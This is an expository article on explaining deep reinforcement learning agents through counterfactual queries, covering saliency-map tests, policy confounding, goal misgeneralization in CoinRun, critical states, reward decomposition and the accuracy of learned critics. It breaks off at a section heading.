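# Interpreting deep reinforcement learning policies through counterfactual queries

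## Policies, values and what a counterfactual query asks

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number that scores the result, and training adjusts the agent so that its scores rise over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Such agents have learned to play Atari games, drive cars and control robots. Their learning is stored in the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, and nobody can tell from the weights alone what the agent would do if, say, an obstacle stood a little further to the left. But anyone who can run the network can find out by feeding it that situation and looking at the output. A counterfactual query is a question about what the agent would do, or what would follow, if the state or the action were different.

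Counterfactual explanations were developed mainly for classifiers, for example to explain why a model refused a loan and what would have changed the decision. Researchers have only partly adapted them to reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviewed more than 250 papers, notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in the field. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), they have so far been applied only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. Adapting them is difficult partly because an agent makes decisions in sequence, whereas a classifier's training examples are independent of one another. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) points out that an agent reaches a state only because of earlier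 states and actions, and that its action there may be aimed at a much later outcome.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalized as Markov decision processes. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the environment returns a reward r (a single number) and moves to a new state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given s and a. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability π(a | s) for each action. Here the policy is a neural network.

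An invented agent, small enough to check by hand, makes this concrete. It moves through a maze with a ghost to avoid and a pill to collect. The state is a pair (g, p), the distances to the ghost and to the pill, both whole numbers from 0 to 10. The agent can advance or retreat, and its policy computes one quantity:

z = g − p/2 − 2

This z is the log-odds of advancing over retreating, so the probability of advancing is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each extra step between agent and ghost adds 1 to z, and each extra step to the pill takes off a half. The agent advances when z is above 0 and otherwise retreats. At (3, 4), z = 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. The policy puts probability 0.73 on retreat, and the agent retreats. (An agent that drew its actions at random from these probabilities would still advance about a quarter of the time.)

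Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from some time t onward, with later rewards usually discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with γ = 0.99 collects a final reward of 1. The reward counts for 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count.

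Returns vary from one run to the next, because the environment and sometimes the policy are random, so the theory works with averages. The value of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows its policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The Q-value also fixes the next action. It is the expected return of taking a in s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

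V(s) is the average of a state's Q-values, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The ghost-and-pill formula contains no values in this sense. A z of −1 measures how strongly the policy favours retreat, not how many points the agent can expect to win or lose.

Whether an agent has any Q-values to consult depends on how its designers built it. Value-based agents learn Q and act on it directly. In Q-learning, the classic method, the agent takes an action, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate a little way towards what it has just seen:

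Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where α is the learning rate. The estimates approach the values of the best possible policy, and the agent acts by choosing the action with the highest Q. The deep Q-network, or DQN, does the same with a neural network in place of a table. For an agent like this the Q-values are the policy: change their order and the action changes.

In an actor-critic agent, one output, the actor, gives the action probabilities, and another, the critic, estimates value. During training, the critic's estimate serves as a baseline that makes the actor's updates less noisy. After training, the actor alone selects actions, so in the standard arrangement deleting the critic would not change the agent's behavior. In A2C, the critic learns V(s), one number per state, which cannot be used to rank the actions available there. In DDPG and soft actor-critic, it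 learns Q(s, a). Both estimates approximate the expected return and may be wrong.

One more definition matters for nearly every measurement of an explanation. An agent that follows its own policy meets some states constantly and others almost never. The visited states are the ones it meets, weighted by how often it meets them. A common formula, which *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) sets out, also discounts later visits:

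d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₕ γʰ P(sₕ = s | s₀, π)

P is the probability that an agent that starts in s₀ is in state s after h steps, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. The ghost-and-pill agent retreats whenever the ghost is within two steps, wherever the pill is. So although a state like (0, 9) is in the state space, the agent may hardly ever reach it, and its behaviour in rarely visited states will barely affect an average over visited ones.

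### Three questions that share a name

One kind of counterfactual query is about what the agent would do in state s′. Suppose the ghost stood at distance 6 and the pill still at 4. Then z = 2, and the agent advances, with probability 0.88. One can also average such answers over a set of states. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a "behavior measure" as any function that turns a policy into a single number, and its worked examples average some function of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations. By one such measure, the ghost-and-pill agent advances in 6 of the 55 states where the ghost is fewer than five steps away. Both the single answer and the average can be computed from the network alone, without playing the game or using the transition function.

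In the question *What would have to change for the agent to choose a′?*, the action is fixed and the state is unknown. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021) defines a counterfactual state as one that involves a minimal change to s such that the policy chooses a′ instead of a. Moving the ghost from 3 to 4 leaves z at exactly 0, which is not enough; moving it to 5 makes the agent advance. The network is enough to check any candidate state, but someone has to search for candidates, and the network's output doesn't guarantee that a state found this way could occur in the game.

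*What would follow if the agent took b instead?* For example, would the ghost have caught the agent if it had advanced at (3, 4)? The formula for z contains nothing about how ghosts move, so answering requires a simulator, a learned model of the environment, or a critic that has already estimated Q(s, b). *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses the transition function to simulate both the agent's policy and the alternative, and suggests training a separate model where no explicit transition function is available. If the environment is random, the same starting point can lead to different trajectories, so the answer should be a spread of outcomes, or the most likely path with a warning that others are possible.

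Published work uses the word "counterfactual" for more than one of these. Olson and colleagues change the picture on the screen until the action changes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word for alternative actions that would have brought a better outcome. Everyday why-questions are also ambiguous. "Why did it retreat rather than advance?" contrasts what philosophers call a fact (what happened) with a foil (what might have happened instead). One answer is that the ghost was at 3, and at 5 the agent would have advanced. Another is that the agent would have been caught if it had advanced. Both may be true, but the second describes the maze, and it explains the decision only if something in the network, or in the training that shaped it, tracked that danger.

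Gajcin and Dusparic propose widening the range further. Besides state features, they would vary the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, outside events and social expectations, and ask how a whole plan or policy would change, as well as a single action. In their example, a taxi passenger puzzled by a detour would like to know that the car is on its way to collect someone else, and that it would have taken the shorter road if its goal had been to drop her off. However, a network responds only to its inputs and memory. If the goal is one of the inputs, "had it pursued another goal" is an ordinary altered-state query. If designers built the goal into the reward during training, the question concerns an agent that someone would first have to train.

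### Why having the network does not settle the matter

The network's output for a single state shows exactly what the agent would do there. The state may have to include history as well as the current image, because agents that play from images often receive the last few frames stacked together, and recurrent policies carry a memory of everything so far. Listing the output for every state quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The ghost-and-pill agent, whose state consists of two distances, has only 121 states, few enough to list by hand; it advances in 63 and retreats in 58. With ten such distances, the list would have almost 26 billion lines. An agent that works from images takes in thousands of pixel values, so it has far more possible states.

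The list also wouldn't explain much. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) defines a complete explanation of a policy as a human-readable function that represents it, and being human-readable is the harder requirement to meet. All 121 lines are correct, but a reader could study them for some time before noticing what the formula shows immediately, that a step of ghost distance counts twice as much as a step of pill distance.

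The list therefore has to be compressed. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents an early attempt, in which robots with various controllers, including deep reinforcement learning, described their own policies in words and answered people's questions about them. The method looks for combinations of yes-or-no conditions that tend to accompany an action. Van der Waa and colleagues object that in larger problems the overview of conditions and actions itself grows too big to follow, and that it reports what the agent does but not why. Other methods train a decision tree to copy the network, or show a few counterfactual states and leave the viewer to generalise. All these methods leave something out or fill something in, and either can introduce mistakes.

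### Two standards for an answer

An answer may match the network's actions. In the strict form, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls functional equivalence, the explanation and the network agree on every input in the domain of interest. Researchers usually settle for agreement on a sample, and the result then depends heavily on the sample. For example, the rule "advance when the ghost is at least 5 steps away" ignores the pill but agrees with the ghost-and-pill agent in 106 of the 121 states, or 88%. The rule would always be right if the agent only met pills at distance 4 or 5, but it is wrong in 3 of the 11 states where the pill is at distance 10.

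The more demanding standard requires an answer to match the computation that produces the actions. A second agent could store the 121 correct actions in a table and look them up. No query about what an agent would do in another state could distinguish the two. But "it weighs the ghost's distance twice as heavily as the pill's" would be true only of the original, which computes z, because the second agent does not weigh distances. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model and the thing it models can behave identically but be built differently. On the same problem in language models, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests based only on a model's outputs measure self-consistency, even when they are called faithfulness tests. *Surrogate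 Fidelity* (2026), on using open models to explain closed ones, scores agreement on outputs separately from agreement on which inputs drive them, because two models can agree on the first but not the second.

How convincing an answer sounds doesn't affect whether it meets either standard. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a distinction that the language-model researchers Jacovi and Goldberg draw between plausibility, how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. "It retreated because the ghost was nearer than the pill" is a plausible account of (3, 4). But the ghost is also nearer than the pill at (7, 8), where the agent advances, so the account can't be the full explanation.

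Even when people agree on the standard, they can disagree about how to measure it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared published measures for explanations that pick out important input features, and showed that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the named features and checks whether the output stays the same; another removes them and checks whether the output changes. Suppose two ghosts are close and either alone would make an agent retreat. An explanation that names one of them passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" can mean several things, and that only the purpose of the explanation can narrow the choice. For an agent, the choice depends largely on whether anyone intends to rely on the answer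 in states that haven't been checked. A rule that matched the agent's actions in every tested state may still fail in the next one, and any reason to expect otherwise must come from knowing something about how the network computes its output.

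## Changing the state and running the network

To query a network directly, an experimenter takes a recorded state, changes something in it, feeds the altered state to the network and reads off the new action probabilities. The weights stay as they were. Starting from (3, 4), for example, someone could hold the pill at distance 4 and move only the ghost:

| Ghost's distance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
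| Probability of advancing | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The probabilities tell an experimenter more than the chosen action does: they climb steadily, while the action flips only once.

Running the network on a given state gives its exact output, so the direct query can check every other method. If a search algorithm proposes a counterfactual state, running the network on it shows whether the action changes. If a decision tree copies the network, running both on the same state shows whether they agree. The experimenter can still choose a poor state or build it incorrectly.

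### Editing the picture or editing the game

When an agent plays from images, an experimenter can edit the picture, for instance by painting background colour over the ghost. This takes little effort and works on any saved frame. But the game draws its pictures from underlying variables such as positions, speeds and the score, and an edited picture may not correspond to any setting of them. The network will still produce an output, but nothing in its training would have made it respond sensibly to such a picture.

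The alternative is to change the game's variables and let the game redraw the screen. This used to be hard for Atari games because the standard emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, exports a state either as a 160 × 210 image or as 1,024 bits of raw memory (*ToyBox*, 2018), and neither labels variables such as an enemy's position. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes rewritten versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that an experimenter can pause at any moment, edit and resume. The agent keeps playing after the edit, so the paper's tests measure stretches of behaviour and depend on the game's rules as well as on the network.

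In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Tosch and colleagues tested the well-known claim that trained agents deliberately dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets above the bricks and clears many of them quickly. They gave an agent boards on which one column had a single brick left, and timed how long that brick lasted. An agent that aimed at tunnels should clear the brick about equally fast on the left and right of the board. This one cleared one central column very quickly and its left neighbour a bit more slowly, while most other bricks took about equally long. It seemed to send the ball to the same few places however the bricks were arranged. The researchers also launched the ball at 72 different angles, and the agent handled most of them, including angles it may never have met in training. But when the ball went straight up and down, the agent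 sometimes kept returning it from the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress.

Even when an experimenter edits the game's variables, the game may undo the change. Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and its enemies appear to follow fixed loops that the program reads from a table. If an experimenter moves an enemy next to the player, the enemy goes straight to the next position in the table. To find out whether the agent avoids enemies, Tosch and colleagues had to replace the rule that moves them. They then started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well, but they noticed that it was using up its jumps, which carry the player past enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly under every movement rule except the one it had trained on. They concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies.

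### Frame stacks and memory

Agents receive stacks of frames because a single image doesn't show which way anything is moving, but the stack complicates even a simple edit. Suppose a version of the ghost-and-pill agent sees the last four ghost distances, and the ghost has been approaching, with distances of 6, 5, 4 and 3. An experimenter who wants to know what the agent would do with the ghost at 6 changes the last number and gets 6, 5, 4, 6. The ghost now jumps back two steps at once, which it cannot do in the game. If the network has learned to calculate speed from the differences between frames, its output will reflect this impossible jump as well as the new distance.

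If the ghost is now at distance 6, its distances over the last four frames could have been 9, 8, 7, 6, or 6, 6, 6, 6, or 3, 4, 5, 6. The ghost is approaching in the first case, standing still in the second and leaving in the third, and a sensible agent might treat them differently. So the question "what if the ghost were at 6?" has no single answer until someone specifies how the ghost got there. Editing the simulator doesn't solve the problem by itself, because old frames stay in the stack for another three steps after the edit. The experimenter has to make the change earlier and let the game redraw all four frames.

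Recurrent agents are even harder to test this way. Their memory is a list of internal numbers that may reflect the whole episode so far, and there is no simple way to correct only the part that concerns the ghost. The experimenter can replay an altered episode from the beginning so that the network builds up a matching memory, but this changes much more than one distance.

### What happened when researchers tested saliency maps

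A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input, brighter where the input has more influence on the output. Some methods repeat a direct query across the screen, blurring a patch of the picture or painting over an object, then running the network again and recording how much the output changes. Others compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Researchers often interpret the bright regions as what the agent is paying attention to, and use them to explain its strategy.

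Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how well such explanations are supported. Of the 90 papers they surveyed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about agents, making 46 separate claims. These papers treated bright regions as the agent's focus in all 46 claims and went on to explain its behaviour in 40. Only three claims came with any further experiment. Some of the others would be hard to test. For example, one paper reported that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that it had not.

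Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim about an agent in a fixed form: certain things on the screen are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. If the claim is right, the saliency map should follow those things when an experimenter moves them. They applied this to agents they had trained on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, editing the games in Toybox and recomputing the maps by three methods (gradients, blurring, and masking whole objects).

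The Breakout claim again concerned the tunnel. The saliency map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent recognises a half-finished tunnel and aims at it. When the experimenters shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The gap's salience depended on its position, which would be unexpected if the agent had a general concept of a tunnel.

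In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score as a kind of clock to tell it how far along its usual route it was. The experimenters interfered with the number in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random values at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, mostly because it died early, yet the brightness of the score hardly changed. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. (The paper's text calls all but one of these statistically insignificant, but its own table has it nearly the other way round, with three of the four significant and all of them weak.)

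This second case is weaker evidence against the map than it first appears. Changing the score disrupted the agent's play, so the map did identify something the network uses. But the map gave almost no indication of how badly any particular change would disrupt play.

The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness. In the blurring maps, brightness correlated weakly with distance in the expected direction for all five enemies (−0.19 to −0.32). But when the experimenters moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant effect, and it was small (−0.13).

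So none of the three explanations held up as stated, and Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them. Their experiments covered two games and one training algorithm, and they call their choice of model arbitrary. The results show that a natural reading of a map can be wrong, but three cases are too few to show how often. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) also consider the maps helpful but insufficient alone, and add that saliency methods were never designed for agents with memory.

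### States the agent never visits

Even flawless ordinary behaviour may not show what an agent has learned. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trace one cause of this to the agent's own policy. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. At first it has to remember the signal. But once it has settled on one route for green and another for purple, its position reveals which signal it saw. The network can then stop remembering the signal without losing reward, as long as the agent keeps to those routes.

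Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. If Φ(s) is the part of the state that the network uses and a is the action, then one form of the definition is

R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side is the reward when the agent reaches Φ(s) by following its own policy. On the right, "do" means that somebody sets Φ(s) from outside and lets everything else about the state vary. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route always gets +1, because it only goes there after a green signal, but if somebody puts it there, it may get +1 or −1.

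To test for the habit, the researchers added a patch of ice that made agents slip from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, an actor-critic method that learns only from the current policy's experience, could no longer choose the right goal. Their returns on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they committed to fixed routes. DQN agents, which also learn from a store of older experience, kept finding the goal when the store held 100,000 steps but did worse when it held 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions were not always enough in another maze.

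The effect doesn't require memory. In another maze from Suau and colleagues, the agent sees eight binary digits, the last of which shows which of two rows it is in. Its best route never enters the bottom row, so it can learn to ignore that digit. Flipping the digit and running the network would reveal this habit, which would not be visible in any amount of recorded play. The mazes are all tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much the effect matters in realistic settings. They point to earlier studies in which agents had learned to rely on timers, their own posture or their previous actions, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies with similar evidence.

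Designers can also build the ambiguity into an environment themselves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. The agents became good at the game, but in these levels "go to the coin", "go to the wall" and "go right" all produce the same behaviour. The program generated the levels at random, so the agents saw plenty of variety, but none of it distinguished between the three goals.

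When researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers then made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. This rules out the wall as its target, so "go right" describes its behavior better than "get the coin" or "reach the wall".

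The critic in these agents behaved differently. It gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. A saliency map of the critic had highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, so the map alone could not show which of the two affected the values. Comparing values with and without a coin settled the question. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps in this way, to suggest hypotheses that are then tested by experiment.

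Someone who only counted coins could easily have missed all this and seen a partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a player who runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from better dodging.

The states included in training strongly affect what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Without such variety, it is hard to predict which cue an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then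 offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape, which its training performance would not have revealed.

### Showing people unfamiliar states

An experimenter who places an agent in arbitrary states risks choosing ones it could never reach. Frost and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent play until a random moment, then switching to a second policy that explores unfamiliar states. After a fixed number of steps, the original agent takes over again, and viewers watch a video of what it does next. The second policy makes only legal moves, so the agent could reach the resulting states itself, at least in the training environment. The method is unlikely to help if the environment will later start the agent in a state it could not have reached in training.

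They tested this in a small grid world of four connected rooms, with participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first task, the agent had trained in one room and usually failed when it started in another. Each participant watched ten clips and then answered ten questions by choosing which of three videos showed what the agent would do if it started in the unfamiliar room. Guessing at random would get 33% of the answers right on average.

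| Clips that participants saw | Picked the right video (10 people per group) | Predicted success or failure (group size) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary play | 4% | 63% (19) |
| Moments when the agent was most certain of its action | 15% | 64% (17) |
| Play from unfamiliar states | 36% | 69% (21) |

The 36% is significantly better than the other two groups' results but barely above chance. People who had seen only ordinary play scored 4%, far worse than chance, presumably because one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeds, and success was all they had seen. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The clips from unfamiliar states seem mainly to have corrected that assumption, without teaching people much about what this agent would do instead.

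In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given start, and the differences between groups were not significant. The groups were small. The researchers also programmed the wandering policy by hand, which is practical in four rooms but not in most environments people care about.

### Averaging over a chosen set of states

Single queries answer questions about single states, and people usually want to know about habits: whether a car tailgates, say. The behaviour measures of Rachum and colleagues turn many queries into one number, usually by averaging:

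m(π) = average of f(π(· | o)) over all observations o in a fixed set D

where f picks out the part of the network's output that matters. For tailgating, D contains observations in which the car is close behind another, and f is one minus the probability of slowing down. The set D stays the same whichever policy one tests, so chance events on the road add no noise. The measure can also be differentiable, so that one can compute which changes to the network's weights would raise or lower it.

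Their worked example concerns collisions on a simulated four-lane highway. The researchers picked six moments when an agent made a move that led to a crash two steps later. It steered left in two of them, steered right in two, and sped up in two. In one of the left-steering cases, the car is in the rightmost lane behind a slower vehicle, and another slow vehicle is even closer in the lane it is about to enter. For each pair, the researchers average the probabilities of the move that led to the crash, and the measure is the average of the three results.

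Suppose that a network gives steering left probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two scenes that test it, steering right 0.3 and 0.1 in another two, and speeding up 0.9 and 0.7 in the last two. (These values are invented.) The pairs average 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, so the collision measure is 0.5. The researchers selected these scenes because an agent had crashed after them, and the score doesn't measure how often a car gets into such scenes, so 0.5 doesn't mean that the car crashes half the time. If more training lowered the score to 0.1, the car would be less likely to make those particular moves in those six scenes, but it might have learned to crash in others.

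Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. One policy may start to overtake when the car ahead is 20 metres away and another at 10 metres, and a measure built on the 20-metre scenes would wrongly suggest that the second policy doesn't overtake. A policy may also give arbitrary outputs for observations it never encounters, and these would be included in the average. The paper describes how three existing explanation methods could take a behaviour measure as their target, but it implements none of them, so the quality of the resulting explanations is still unknown.

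The measure is therefore only as informative as the set of states it is computed over. The ghost-and-pill agent advances in 11% of the states where the ghost is fewer than five steps away and in 86% of the others. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one could make the agent seem timid or bold. To interpret either figure, a reader has to know which states it covers and whether the agent is ever likely to reach them.

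## Learned values and simulated outcomes of other actions

Running a network on altered states shows what the agent would do elsewhere. People often ask instead why it did not take some other action where it was, and an agent with learned Q-values has a number ready for every alternative. If the agent chose a and someone asks about b, the difference

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

is the estimated cost of switching. Suppose that a value-based version of the ghost-and-pill agent has learned, at (3, 4), a Q-value of 2 for retreating and −1 for advancing. Advancing would then cost an estimated 3 points of return.

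The 3 points measure the loss from a single step towards the ghost followed by normal play, which might well begin with a retreat, so they don't show how a bolder strategy would score. In a game where the agent can undo a bad move on the next turn, the gap may be close to zero even for an action that would be disastrous if the agent kept repeating it.

### Picking out the moments that matter

An agent's next action usually makes little difference, so random clips of its behaviour mostly show unimportant decisions. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) builds video summaries from the states where the agent's decision most affects its return. *I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries judged agents' capabilities better than people who watched baseline summaries, and better still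 when the algorithm also made the selected states more varied.

According to Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, methods of this kind usually compare the preferred action with either the second-best or the worst one. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use the average over all actions instead. They call a state critical if

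maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t

for some threshold t, which means that acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. The choice of formula matters. Say a car is heading for an obstacle and can brake, swerve, carry on or speed up, with Q-values of 10, 9.9, 0 and 0. The best action beats the second best by only 0.1, so a rule that looked at that gap would skip the scene. The formula above gives about 5.

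Huang and colleagues also tried, without using Q-values, to find the states where the choice of action matters. They trained their agents with soft actor-critic, which encourages the policy to act randomly as well as to collect reward, so the action probabilities should be concentrated only in those states. In practice they found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to increase its measured randomness. For example, if the environment cuts off extreme actions at a limit, the policy's output can vary widely beyond that limit without any effect.

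The researchers hoped that a list of critical states would expose an agent's misunderstandings, since a car that doesn't treat a red light as critical has missed something basic. In a first study with 72 people, they tested this on Pong with lists they had written themselves. People who saw the agent make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it significantly less. When the list left out a critical state or included an unimportant one, trust did not change significantly. Even after seeing a faultless list, almost half of the participants would still have taken over from the agent in a critical state. When a policy is copied into a decision tree, value gaps can also show which of the copy's mistakes would do the most harm.

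### Splitting the gap by type of reward

A gap of 3 points doesn't show what the points are for. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed as an explanation method in 2019, splits each Q-value into one part for every kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

In a deep network, each part comes from its own output layer, and all of these share the layers below. The agent acts on the sum, and a bar chart shows the parts. If the ghost-and-pill agent earns points for pills and loses points when the ghost catches it, its values at (3, 4) might split like this:

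| | Pills | Ghost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Advance | 6 | −7 | −1 |
| Difference | −3 | 6 | 3 |

By these estimates, retreating gives up 3 points from pills to avoid losing 6 points to ghosts. This breakdown is much closer than the total alone to a reason a person would accept. It is also easier to check, because a designer who knew that ghosts in this part of the maze were harmless would see that the −7 was wrong.

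The split is only as informative as its categories, which someone has to choose before training. Amitai and colleagues trained agents to drive on a simulated highway, with rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and a penalty for crashing. Their network had a separate output layer for each of the three rewards but none for crashes, so viewers could not tell from the chart how much of an action's low value came from collision risk. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) also points out that designers have to build both the agent and its reward function for this method. It can't be applied directly to an agent that has learned only total values.

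### When something else chooses the action

An explanation that cites a value-based agent's Q-values refers to something the agent uses to choose actions, but the agent uses only their order. Doubling every Q-value would double the gaps between them without changing how the agent plays. Good play is therefore evidence that the best action usually has the highest Q-value, but not that the gaps are the right size.

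Q-learning also tends to overestimate action values, because its update takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 1, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The larger of the two estimates then averages 1.25. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates to reduce this bias, and Amitai and colleagues used a deep version of it for their drivers.

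In an actor-critic agent, even the order may be wrong. Take the original ghost-and-pill agent at (3, 4), where z = −1, and suppose that it was trained together with a critic that estimates Q-values:

| | Actor's probability | Critic's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| Retreat | 0.73 | 0.9 |

The agent retreats, although the critic's estimate for advancing is 0.3 higher. The explanation "It retreated because retreating was worth more" would therefore be false by the critic's estimates. If the critic had instead assigned 0.9 to advancing and 1.2 to retreating, the explanation would have sounded right, but the actor would still have produced the same probabilities because z = −1, as it would without a critic.

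Such disagreements can arise because the actor learns in small steps and may not have caught up with the critic when training stopped. The critic may also have changed its estimate late in training, or (3, 4) may be a state the agent rarely visits, where the two networks extrapolate differently. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained come close to a real example, since their critic assigned its highest value to the spot before the end wall while their actors kept running through it.

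The critic's estimates helped train the actor, so "the critic once ranked retreating first, and this pushed the actor towards it" could be a true explanation. But it refers to the critic as it was then, and checking it would take saved copies from training. A simpler check is to count how often, on the visited states, the critic's top action is also the actor's. Where they agree, the gaps between the critic's values at least favour the actor's top action. Probes could test whether the actor's own hidden layers contain some estimate of the danger.

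### How accurate are learned critics?

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how well critics' estimates match the returns that agents collect. They examined PPO and a related method, TRPO, on simulated walking and hopping robots. The critics in these agents estimate V(s), and their estimates were off by about 50% on average for states they had not trained on.

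The critics had nevertheless learned their training task well. A critic of this kind does not train on true values, which nobody knows, but on a target:

target = V_old(s) + A

V_old is the critic's previous estimate, and A is a correction that combines observed rewards with more of the old estimates. On new states, the critics predicted this target with a small error, but they failed to predict the true value because the target was inaccurate. On the states used for training, the error against real returns was also quite small, so a developer who tested a critic only on those states would have seen no problem.

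These critics were still useful for training, since agents without any baseline reached almost ten times less reward. A rough estimate is good enough for a baseline, but an explanation needs a more accurate one. Accuracy also helped in training, where a far more accurate baseline, fitted to five million steps of experience, reduced the noise in the actor's updates much more.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the values of states, not the ranking of actions, so their 50% figure is a reason to distrust small gaps but doesn't show how often a critic would rank two actions wrongly. Getting Q-values from a V(s) critic requires simulating one step for each action and looking up the value of the resulting state. Suppose that advancing and retreating lead to states truly worth 90 and 100. If the critic puts both 50% too low, it gives 45 and 50, which halves the gap but keeps the order. If it is only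 10% too high on the first and 10% too low on the second, it gives 99 and 90, which reverses the order.

Five years later, in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) still described critics as getting stuck in poor solutions and struggling to fit the actual return. To address this, they make many slightly altered copies of the critic and search among them for one that fits better. On common robot-control benchmarks, this improved the value predictions, and the agents earned higher returns.

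### One value, many futures

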